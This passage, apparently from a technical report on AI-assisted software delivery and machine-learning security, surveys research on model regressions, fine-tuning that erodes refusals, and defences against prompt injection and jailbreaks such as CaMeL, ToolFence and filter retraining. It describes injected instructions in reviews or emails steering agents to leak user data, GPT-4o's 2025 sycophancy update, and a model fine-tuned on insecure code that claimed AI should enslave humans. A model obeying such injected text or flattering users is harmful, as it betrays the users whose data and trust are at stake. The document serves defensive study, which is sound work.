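In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) examined code rather than survey answers, which depend on what people remember and believe. They compared 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent that can change many files at once, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. Their method, difference-in-differences, measures how much the adopters changed and subtracts how much the other projects changed over the same months. This removes trends that affected both groups, but not every other difference between them.

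In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but this gain was gone after two months. Warnings from an automated code checker rose by 30 percent, and the code's complexity, a measure of how hard it is for people to understand, rose by about 41 percent. Both increases lasted.

The warnings cover reliability, maintainability and security together, and some are false alarms, so a 30 percent rise in warnings does not mean 30 percent more vulnerabilities. Much of the increase came from the projects having more code. After allowing for size, He and colleagues found no significant effect of Cursor on the number of warnings, but complexity was still about 9 percent higher than in comparable projects. The tool did not clearly make each line worse, but teams had more code to check, and it was harder to read.

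He and colleagues found that complexity and warnings slowed later development. That slowdown probably explains only part of why the early gain disappeared, since complexity would have had to triple to cancel it. They think some developers also became frustrated and stopped using the tool. The study is stronger evidence about cause than DORA's survey, but half of the projects had three contributors or fewer. A company with compulsory code review might do better. The data end in August 2025, and coding tools have improved a lot since.

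#### CircleCI's data

More recent figures come from CircleCI, which sells automated building and testing of software. CircleCI collects the data from its own customers' use of the service, and it benefits if companies worry about their testing. The data distinguish feature branches, where developers work on changes separately, from the main branch, the shared copy from which teams usually release.

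In early 2026, according to CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026), the median team had 15 percent more throughput on feature branches than a year earlier, but 7 percent less on the main branch. Only 70.8 percent of runs on the main branch succeeded, the lowest share in more than five years, and a typical team needed 72 minutes to repair a failure, the report found. However, a failed run is not necessarily a failed release, because often an automated test has caught a mistake before users could see it.

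*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), an article in CircleCI's newsletter, covers more than 22 million runs from August. By then, success rates on the main branch had recovered from their low, and teams were repairing failures sooner even though they ran more checks. This recovery suggests that AI-written code does not necessarily make delivery less stable.

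Finished work had not kept pace with new work, however. Since the first quarter, daily activity had grown by 40 percent on feature branches and by 17 percent on the main branch. Confident Commit explains the cost with Little's Law, a formula from operations research:

average time per change = average number of changes in progress ÷ average number finished per week

If a team has 20 changes in progress and finishes 10 a week, each change takes an average of two weeks. If AI lets the team have 40 in progress but it still finishes 10 a week, the average rises to four weeks. An urgent security fix can then arrive later, unless the team puts it ahead of the other work.

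CircleCI also cites the fastest 5 percent of teams as evidence that some companies have solved the problem. Bowley doubts this in *More code, less delivery*, because that group's automated runs averaged six seconds in the earlier report, which is hardly enough time to build and test a substantial program.

Companies can expand their checks as their output grows. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify reviewed its quality controls after AI more than doubled the number of changes its developers merged each month. The company changed its testing, its monitoring and its ability to roll back a bad release by returning users to an earlier version.

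### Attackers who learn faster

If new Firefox code was safer during its honeymoon because attackers needed time to understand it, that protection shrinks when an AI model can find and exploit flaws quickly. An attacker could have a model search 290,000 new lines as soon as Mozilla publishes them, weeks before most users receive the release. Changing the code often would then do little to keep attackers out.

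Developers can use the same models. In an open-source project such as Firefox, attackers and developers can start searching the code on the same day. The online shop has an advantage with the code it writes itself, because it can search that code before anyone outside sees the finished feature. But a defender who finds a flaw still has to repair it, test the repair and get it to users, while an attacker may need only one flaw that works. If AI finds flaws faster than a team can review repairs, the backlog of repairs grows.

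Staying on an old version would not solve this, because most of the known flaws in Firefox were in old code, which AI can also search. Many of the same discoveries would affect users of the slow version, so they would need repairs just as urgently.

New features are less urgent than security fixes, and a company can release the two on different schedules. Mozilla did this with a slow-release version of Firefox, which got security updates alongside the rapid releases but kept the same features for about a year. A company worried about flaws in new code can do the same, but maintaining two versions takes extra work.

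Clark and colleagues' data end in 2013, so they can't show whether the honeymoon still exists now that AI is used to find flaws. Repeating their analysis on recent versions would help. In their study, 41.5 percent of the flaws in rapid-release code were found while the version that introduced them was current. If AI has ended the honeymoon, that share should now be much higher. The age of all newly reported flaws would be a poor guide, because AI searches may also be finding flaws that had gone unnoticed in old code for years.

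## Why are changes to a machine-learning model harder to check than changes to code?

Agile teams can release every week because each change is small enough to test and reverse separately. In a machine-learning product, teams can still do this with changes to the surrounding code, but often not with changes to the model.

### One change can alter every answer

Programmers divide code into parts that affect one another only through defined connections. Somebody who rewrites an online shop's login page, for example, doesn't have to retest the shop's delivery charges. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) explains why models lack such divisions.

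Suppose the shop trains a small model to predict late parcels from the carrier, the distance and the weather forecast. Training sets how much each input counts, which depends on what the other inputs already explain. If the shop buys a better forecast and retrains the model, the carrier and the distance may count for less, so predictions can change even for parcels sent in good weather. Sculley and colleagues at Google call this entanglement and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The rule also covers training settings and the choice of training examples.

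Improving an input can also make a model less accurate. If the old forecast always predicted too little rain, the model will have learned to compensate. Once the weather service corrects its error, the model keeps compensating and its predictions get worse, although nobody at the shop has changed anything. A compiler can list which parts of a program depend on which, but Sculley and colleagues found that comparable tools for data were far less common.

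Shortcuts make entanglement worse. When the shop expands to a second country, it might train a second model to correct the first one's predictions there, because that is quicker than building a standalone model. The correction then depends on the first model's mistakes, so fixing those mistakes can make the combined predictions worse. Sculley and colleagues count this as technical debt, but they argue from experience and don't measure how often such problems occur.

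In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT's model GPT-4o made it flatter users and encourage their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. Testing changes separately can't reveal a problem that occurs only when they are combined.

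### A failure without a faulty line

A programmer can search the code for the number if the shop's returns page shows the wrong deadline, but there may be no line of code to find if the error comes from the chatbot's model. The model calculates its answer using billions of weights, which also help to produce all its other answers. The team can correct the training examples and train the model again, but other answers may change too. It can also add an instruction to the system prompt or filter the output, but the weights will still contain the error.

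Finding the cause of a change in a model's behavior can take months, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175 percent more often in ChatGPT's answers. About four months later, OpenAI traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5 percent of all answers but two-thirds of the uses of "goblin". During training, a scoring rule meant to encourage this personality had given higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures such as goblins, and the habit had spread to answers without the personality. OpenAI removed the rule and filtered the training data, but by then it had already started training GPT-5.5. That model had the same habit, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it.

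Goblins are harmless, and people noticed them because the word is odd. A slight tendency to approve undeserved refunds would be harder to spot.

A company that has kept the old weights can go back to them, but doing so removes all of the update's improvements along with the one failure.

### How a better average can hide new failures

Suppose the shop tests an old and a new model on the same 10,000 customer questions. The old model answers 9,000 correctly and the new one 9,100.

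| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 8,750 | 250 | 9,000 |
| Old model wrong | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,100 | 900 | 10,000 |

Suppose a new version of a customer-service model raises accuracy from 90 to 91 percent on 10,000 test questions. It fixes 350 answers but breaks 250 others, which make up more than a quarter of its 900 errors. If those 250 all concern damaged goods, customers who ask about damaged goods will find the new version much worse. With ordinary code, the team might keep the fixes and remove whatever broke the other answers, but a new set of weights brings the fixes and the new errors together.

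Researchers call an answer that was right in the old version and is wrong in the new one a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of previously right answers that break, in this case 250 out of 9,000, or 2.8 percent. (Some researchers divide by all the cases instead, which would give 2.5 percent.)

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) counts negative flips, which are questions the old model answered correctly and the new one gets wrong, in real updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Between Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, average accuracy rose on every test, but every test also had some negative flips.

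| Test | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Previously right answers that broke |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | +7.5 | 180 of 3,437 (5.2%) |
| HumanEval (programming) | +1.2 | 15 of 125 (12.0%) |
| MBPP (programming) | +2.8 | 40 of 296 (13.5%) |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | +2.1 | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) |

The multiple-choice result is probably less bad than it looks. The models had to answer without working anything out first, and the old model got well under half of the questions right. It also had little confidence in most of the correct answers that the new model got wrong, so many of those may have been lucky guesses.

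On the programming tests, the old model's confidence was a much weaker guide to what would break, so a team can't find all its regressions by retesting only the cases where the old version had low confidence. The models were small, and Sheng and Lu switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode, so regression rates for the best current models may be quite different. The shop can measure its own rate without access to the weights by saving its test questions and comparing the two versions' answers one by one.

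A team can cause negative flips without retraining its language model. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines what happens when a team replaces only the retriever, the component that finds documents for the model to read. If the shop's new retriever fetches the wrong returns policy, the model will get a question wrong that it used to answer correctly. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), adding a category is a common cause of negative flips in systems that sort things into categories. After a shop adds "armchair" to its image search, the system may misfile some pictures that it used to file correctly under "chair".

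Developers can reduce negative flips, but doing so has drawbacks. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lists several ways, such as training the new model partly to imitate the old one, combining several models, or keeping the old model and choosing between the two answers. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10 percent of questions back to the old model. This clearly raised accuracy in only one of the three cases they report, by 1.8 points, because the old model also fails on questions that the new one gets right. They also picked the warning signals after seeing the results. A company using this method would have to keep two models running.

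### How harmless training can weaken safeguards

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. Companies then often train these models further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning. The shop might fine-tune a model on 100 of its friendliest customer conversations to improve the tone.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how this kind of training affects refusals. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The model gave unsafe answers to 6 percent of the harmful requests in a standard test before the fine-tuning and 75 percent after it. For two versions with extra safety training, the rate rose from zero to 60 and 86 percent. The standard model's score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 69 to 55 percent.

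The damage was shallow, since ten examples of refusals were enough to bring the rate back to zero. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model could still recognise a harmful request, but recognising one no longer led it to refuse. To test this, they copied the internal state of the final layer from the safe version into the damaged one at the start of each answer. This restored 97 percent of the safe version's preference for refusing.

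How a team fine-tunes a model strongly affects how safely it answers. LoRA, a method that needs less computing power, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small number of additional ones. After LoRA training on 100 examples, the standard Llama model gave unsafe answers to 2 percent of the requests, less than before the training. After 5,000 examples, it gave unsafe answers to 45 percent.

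Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found less damage. They used LoRA on four small models, and on tasks with checkable answers, the two largest, with 8 billion weights each, ended up about as safe as they had started. They also found a fault in how researchers measure safety. Some models trained on multiple-choice questions answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the program that judged the answers labelled many of these answers unsafe. This probably doesn't explain Guo and colleagues' result, because the Alpaca examples have full written answers.

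Models that other developers have fine-tuned for particular fields vary just as much. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compares two medical versions of the same Llama model. On its measure of unsafe answers, the original scored 1.6, one medical version scored 61.2 and the other scored 4.8. *NeST* (2026) tested ten fine-tuned models against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals. The average share of successful attacks rose from 44.5 to 53.8 percent, and a repair after fine-tuning cut it to 0.8 percent. Since nobody can yet predict reliably which fine-tuned version will lose its safeguards, a team has to repeat its safety tests after every round of training.

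Repeating the old tests may not reveal everything a change has done to a model. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. Because the questions were selected, 20 percent is a poor estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary use. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it. The models that gave malicious answers usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a team that tested only refusals could have missed the change.

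The shop's €50 limit on refunds is part of the payment code, so fine-tuning the model can't weaken it.

### What training for robustness costs

Image classifiers can fail after tiny changes to a picture. Xiong, Buffett and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development*, mention an attack that needed to change only one pixel. The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to answer correctly anyway. Its usual form comes from Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They look for weights that solve this problem:

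minimise over θ: the average, over examples (x, y) from D, of [ the maximum, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

- **θ** stands for the model's weights.
- **x** is an input, such as a picture, **y** is its correct label, and **D** is the source of the examples.
- **δ** is the attacker's change to the input, **‖δ‖** is its size, and **ε** is the largest size allowed.
- **f_θ(x + δ)** is the model's answer to the changed input.
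- **L** is the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse.

The maximum represents the most damaging change the attacker may make. The minimum is over the model's weights, so training aims for weights that perform as well as possible on average against such changes. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses models trained with ε = 4/255, which means the attacker can shift each colour value by at most four steps on a scale from 0 to 255, a change people would hardly notice.

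Nobody can find the exact worst change to a picture for a large model in a reasonable time, so developers approximate it in K small steps. Each step uses a forward and backward pass through the model to find how each pixel affects the loss, then changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss and trims the total change if it exceeds the limit ε. After K steps, one more forward and backward pass updates the model's weights. Ordinary training needs only this last pass, so adversarial training takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation.

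The models in the 2026 study had K = 3, so training them took about four times as much computation as usual. Three of the four main models were trained for 300 passes through the training images, which took about as much computation as 1,200 ordinary passes.

Researchers have found variants of adversarial training that need less computation. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2019) used each backward pass both to improve the attack and to update the weights. They trained on each batch of pictures several times in a row and made fewer rounds through the data, which brought the total computation close to that of ordinary training. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) used a single attack step from a random starting point, which takes about twice the computation of ordinary training. However, a model trained this way can suddenly lose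 its resistance to stronger attacks while still withstanding the single-step attack.

A developer should therefore test with a stronger attack than the one used in training. This is practical because the test runs only once per version. A 100-step attack on 1,000 test pictures takes about 100,000 forward and backward passes, while one ordinary round of training on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million pictures, takes over ten times as many.

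The method is harder to apply to language models. An attacker who writes to the shop's chatbot can type anything, so no natural ε limits the change. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) instead made small changes to the numbers that represent the words inside the model. This takes much less computation than searching for attacks made of real words, but a model that resists these changes won't necessarily resist a cleverly worded prompt injection.

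#### What a certificate guarantees

Adversarial training leaves open whether a better attack would succeed. Certified robustness gives a mathematical guarantee that, for a particular input, no change up to a stated size can alter the model's answer. A common method is randomised smoothing, from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and gives the most common answer. If that answer wins for at least a share p of the noisy copies, the guarantee covers every change smaller than

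R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the amount of noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of all the squared pixel changes.

Because the system estimates p from samples, the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9 percent. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture. On ImageNet, they certified the correct answer for 49 percent of the pictures against changes of up to 0.5.

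The guarantee doesn't show that the model's answer is right, so a wrong answer can also be certified. It doesn't cover other kinds of change, such as rotating the picture by a few degrees, which alters many pixels a lot. It also applies to only one set of weights, so a team that retrains every month needs new certificates every month.

### Does robustness reduce accuracy?

Robust models often do worse on ordinary inputs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that this can be unavoidable, and constructed a simple problem to prove it. A model must decide whether the answer is +1 or −1, using one strong clue that is right 95 percent of the time and many weak clues. Each weak clue is a random number whose average is shifted very slightly toward the right answer.

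Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues, each with an average of +0.03 or −0.03 (depending on the right answer) and a standard deviation of 1. Each is almost useless alone, but the average of all 10,000 has the correct sign 99.9 percent of the time. An attacker who can shift every clue by 0.06 can turn +0.03 into −0.03, which makes the same method wrong 99.9 percent of the time. A model that uses only the strong clue is unaffected by this attack, but it can be at most 95 percent accurate.

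Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit that holds however a model combines the clues. If the strong clue is right with probability p, any model with ordinary accuracy 1 − q has an accuracy under attack of at most q × p/(1 − p). For p = 0.95 and an ordinary accuracy of 99 percent, the limit is 0.01 × 19, or 19 percent. More data wouldn't raise this limit, because the conflict between the two kinds of accuracy is part of the task itself.

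Real pictures may allow a model to be both accurate and robust. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness*, measured the distances between pictures from different categories in several standard collections. The categories were far enough apart that an attacker could not turn a picture from one into a picture from another within the usual ε. Such a model should therefore exist for these pictures, and the difficulty is finding it through training.

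More data and better methods have narrowed the gap between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues showed in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that learning to be robust can take far more examples than learning to be accurate. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues used an image generator to make millions of extra training pictures. Their best model reached about 93 percent ordinary accuracy and 71 percent under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures. Madry and colleagues' model had reached about 87 and 46 percent, measured against a weaker attack. In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), Pang, Lin and colleagues attributed part of the conflict between robustness and accuracy to the standard training objective, which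 requires the same answer everywhere within ε of an input, even where the right answer changes.

Researchers were still trying to close the accuracy gap between ordinary and robust models in 2026. Ordinary training easily gets above 95 percent on CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* (2026) is subtitled "The Hidden Accuracy Cost of Adversarial Robustness", and *Robust Alignment* (2026) proposes another method for reconciling accuracy with robustness. Tsipras and colleagues proved that the two goals can conflict, but the later results suggest that much of the accuracy loss on real pictures comes from imperfect training. For now, a company has to decide whether attacks are likely enough to justify that loss. The shop has little reason to accept more mistakes in its image search, which hardly anyone would want to attack. A filter that looks for banned goods in sellers' photographs is a better candidate for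 robust training.

### Which costs slow a team down?

A company can avoid some of the delay by paying for more computing power. Adversarial training with K = 3 turns a one-day training run into a four-day run on the same machines, but a company with four times as many machines can roughly keep its schedule. Comparing two versions on 10,000 saved questions and repeating an automated test of refusals also require mainly computing power. Randomised smoothing raises computing costs after release as well, because the system must process many noisy copies of every picture that a customer sends.

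Adding machines helps much less when the work requires human judgement. Someone at the shop must read the 250 broken answers and decide whether the new model is still worth releasing. If the team retrains the model to fix them, other answers may break, so the team has to rerun the comparison and read the new failures. A weekly release schedule leaves time for only a few such rounds. The team can keep that schedule for the website and the payment rules, and release new weights only when they have passed these checks.

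## Should defences be built in beforehand or repaired quickly after attacks?

Checking new weights can take days, while an attacker who finds a way to fool the online shop's chatbot can repeat it within minutes. To prepare, the shop can design the product so that a fooled model can't do much damage, which is the secure-by-design approach. Or it can watch for successful attacks and block each kind soon after it appears, which is closer to agile development.

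Researchers have tested both strategies on language models, but mostly against different attacks. The built-in designs target prompt injection, while the main experiment on quick repair used jailbreaks, in which the attacker is the user. Success rates from the two kinds of test can't be compared directly.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) is a design for agents, which are language models that plan several steps and use tools. It assumes that hidden instructions will sometimes fool a model. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's three parts: a planning model, a reading model and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs programs.

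Suppose a customer asks the shop's bot to email a summary of a sofa's reviews. One review contains a hidden instruction to send the customer's home address to a stranger.

1. The planning model sees the customer's request and a list of tools, but no reviews. It writes a short program that fetches the reviews, has the reading model summarise them and emails the summary to the customer.
2. The interpreter runs the program and fetches the reviews. It labels them with their source and with who may read them.
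3. The reading model summarises the reviews. The hidden instruction may fool it, but it has no tools, so it can't send anything. The interpreter labels the summary as derived from reviews.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the shop's policy. This is a piece of code that looks at the action, its details and their labels, and then allows or blocks the action.

The planning model never receives the summary, so the hidden instruction can't add a step to the program, but the attacker can still make the summary false.

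The labels matter when untrusted text supplies part of an action. For example, a customer might ask the bot to send a gift receipt to the address in a friend's message. A hidden instruction could make the reading model return a stranger's address. The program would follow the right steps but send the receipt to the wrong person. Because the label shows that the address came from a message, the policy can block the email. The same policy would block legitimate gift receipts, so the shop has to decide how strict to be.

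### What the protection costs

In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) ran CaMeL on four collections of simulated tasks, using Alibaba's model Qwen3-max. The best known is AgentDojo, which covers office work, banking, messaging and travel. ASB includes attacks on an agent's stored memory, AgentLAB spreads attacks over many steps, and MCPTox hides them in tool descriptions.

| Test | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary tasks completed, CaMeL |
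|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 21.2% | 0% | 66.3% | 43.1% |
| ASB | 40.2% | 10.4% | 71.5% | 45.3% |
| AgentLAB | 76.3% | 35.2% | 62.4% | 40.1% |
| MCPTox | 38.1% | 12.3% | 67.2% | 44.4% |

CaMeL stopped every attack in the AgentDojo tests, but the agent completed about a third fewer ordinary tasks. Some attacks still worked in the other tests. Those in MCPTox may have worked because CaMeL's planning model treats tool descriptions as trusted.

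Li and colleagues compared CaMeL with their own defence, ToolFence, and may not have tuned CaMeL as carefully. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original evaluation of CaMeL found a comparatively modest loss of completed tasks. Some of the disagreement may come from CaMeL's policy checks, which researchers can switch off. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching them on halves the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completes. A small loss measured without the checks is therefore a poor guide for an organisation that needs them.

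CaMeL also uses more computing power. With GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) and 2.73 times as many output tokens as without a defence, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). Li and colleagues found that CaMeL took 12.95 times as long on 200 AgentDojo runs. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that a version of CaMeL used 1.88 times the tokens. A comparable design used 29.6 times the tokens because it sent the whole history back to the planning model at every step. Planning only once saves a lot of computation, but the agent then can't change its plan.

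ToolFence is designed to keep most of the protection while letting the agent add steps to its plan. If the agent needs a step that the original plan left out, a separate model reviews the request and can grant a narrow permission. Ordinary code still checks each action. On AgentDojo, this stopped every attack and reduced task completion by only two percentage points, but runs took 1.63 times as long as they did without a defence.

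Li and colleagues also removed parts of ToolFence to see what each did. In a test on ASB with Meta's Llama 3.3, the full system completed 44.3 percent of tasks under attack and let 5.1 percent of attacks succeed. Without the extra permissions, completed tasks fell to 35.8 percent and attack success barely changed. Without the checks on details such as the recipient, attack success rose to 24 percent. So it should be possible to make such systems more useful without giving up the checks that protect them. With Qwen3-max, 29.4 percent of the AgentLAB attacks still succeeded against ToolFence.

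### Attacks that CaMeL does not cover

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies three gaps: CaMeL trusts the user's request, an attacker can manipulate what the system tells the user, and information can leak through side channels. If a customer copies text from an attacker's website into the chat, the planning model receives that text. ToolFence has the same weakness. In one of its tests, the checks allowed five of 285 unauthorised actions, and all five came from a task where the user's own request contained the attacker's account number.

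A side channel reveals information indirectly, for example through how long a program takes. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's labels can miss such leaks. If a program skips a step because of a secret value, anyone who notices the skipped step learns something about the secret, but CaMeL doesn't label the result as secret. They built a system with machine-checked proofs about how information flows through it. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their system completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs.

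CaMeL also checks one action at a time. The shop may want every refund to have a log entry before the conversation ends, and checking actions individually can't enforce that. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check the planning model's whole program before any tool runs. If the program can break a rule, their system shows the planning model how, and the model tries again. Checking the program first also avoids starting a long job that the policy would block at the last step. The checker simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

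A control outside the model protects only what its designers connect it to. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a control based on CaMeL that checked an agent's commands, using 200 combinations of attacks and tasks with each of five models. The control barely changed the attack success rate, while training a model to resist injected instructions helped. However, the control left out CaMeL's interpreter and separate reading model, and *INFUSE* limits its conclusion to this adaptation. The result suggests that copying one part of a secure design may not provide the protection of the whole design.

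### Simpler designs for narrower jobs

A shop may not need anything as elaborate as CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The examples below apply these designs to the shop.

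| Design | How it works in the shop | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list, such as "show last order", and never sees the result | The bot can't help with anything outside the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading any messages | A message can change the text of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each review and fills in fixed categories, which ordinary code then counts | A review can lie about its own product |
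| Dual model | A planning model handles values without seeing them, and a model without tools reads the text | The reading model can return a false value |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Untrusted text can still change the content of a step |
| Context minimisation | The system turns the customer's message into a database search, then deletes the message before the model writes its answer | The message can distort the search |

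These restrictions do little to limit a system with a narrow job. The shop could use an action selector for orders and map-reduce for reviews, and most customers wouldn't notice. The restrictions would limit a programming assistant more. In the safest version that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider, the assistant receives only a strictly formatted list of what outside code can do, without explanations or examples.

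"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current kinds of language models, and recommends building agents for specific jobs and combining several designs. It supports this with ten worked examples rather than measured attacks. One co-author, Debenedetti, also led the work on CaMeL. The reasoning is still easy to check, because if a model can choose only from five harmless actions, hidden text cannot make it take any other action.

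### When one agent instructs another

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, but Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't protect the group. Suppose one of the shop's agents reads reviews and another sends emails. A coordinating agent requests a summary of the reviews and puts it into a message to the email agent. The email agent's planning model treats the whole message as a trusted request from its user, including any hidden instruction from the reviews that survived the summary.

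Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The receiving agent's planning model can't see the data. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on something a tool returned, and the labels are sent with the data.

Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and ran 949 attacked tasks per model in each setup. Averaged over five models, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none with multi-CaMeL. Almost all the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but this doesn't show it is immune. The attacks were fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers had some success against every leading model.

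CaMeL reduced task completion less for stronger models. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate for those two by less than one additional point. Most failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. In the shop, an agent might plan to track one parcel and then find that the order was split into two. Better planners can write programs that anticipate such cases, so the drop in completion may keep shrinking.

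These experiments ran without policy checks. Multi-CaMeL also works only where agents form a hierarchy with a single agent at the top. Agents that share memory or talk to one another freely would need further rules.

### Why outside limits can survive a model update

If the supplier replaces the model behind the shop's bot with one that is easier to talk into refunds, the €50 limit in the payment code still applies. The interpreter in CaMeL likewise checks the same policy whichever model wrote the program. A defence inside the model can be lost when the model changes, as the fine-tuning experiments showed.

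The shop still has to test the new model, which may write worse programs, misread more reviews or approve more undeserved refunds of €49. A new tool also needs a new policy, because an old one may not cover what the tool can do. The outside limit caps the damage from a regression that the tests miss, so changing models often is less risky.

### Repairing a filter after an attack

Built-in limits are less useful when the answer itself is harmful. If a user persuades a chatbot to explain how to commit a crime, there is no further step, such as a payment, that other code could block. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) noted that people had often broken new defences against jailbreaks within hours. They asked how well a company could protect its system by accepting this and repairing its defences quickly.

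They worked with a filter, a small language model that checks each message before the main model answers it. The repair has three steps:

1. The team observes a successful jailbreak.
2. Another language model writes many variants of it that use the same strategy to ask for other harmful things.
3. The team trains the filter on these variants and on an equal number of harmless messages.

Peng and colleagues tried this with six jailbreak strategies and three main models, including GPT-4o. They made 1,000 attempts to write variants for each strategy. After the filter's developers had seen one example of each strategy, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for familiar attacks and more than 15 for unfamiliar ones. Over both kinds of attack, the average success rate was 12 percent when the filter trained only on the observed examples and about 1.3 percent when it trained on the variants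 too.

"Unfamiliar" here means an altered version of one of the same six strategies. The experiment doesn't show how well the filter would work against a completely new strategy, or against attackers who study the repaired filter and adapt to it. Simpler repairs, such as lists of text patterns to block, generalised less well. The lists worked well on familiar attacks but lost much of their effect on altered ones.

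Every repair method that Peng and colleagues tested also made the system refuse more harmless messages. The increase was small for the retrained filter, but the researchers trained and tested it on harmless messages from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations. A shop whose customers write differently could see more wrongful refusals, so it should test a repaired filter on its own customers' messages, including unusual but harmless ones.

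Repairing a separate filter leaves the main model's weights unchanged, so a message that passes the filter gets the same kind of answer as before. The shop has to check what the filter blocks, but it doesn't have to compare 10,000 answers again, as it would after changing the model.

### Why a hardened model needs new attacks

Google DeepMind has applied a similar cycle to its main model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company runs automated attacks against successive versions of Gemini. The attacks hide instructions in an email or a calendar entry to make the model send a user's private data to a stranger. Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, at least one attack program succeeded on more than 70 percent of the test examples in every setting, and finding a highly effective attack cost less than $10.

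The researchers generated thousands of successful attacks, paired them with safe responses and added them to Gemini 2.5's training data. They report no noticeable loss of general ability. The improvement in security depended heavily on how they measured it.

| Attack success rate | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
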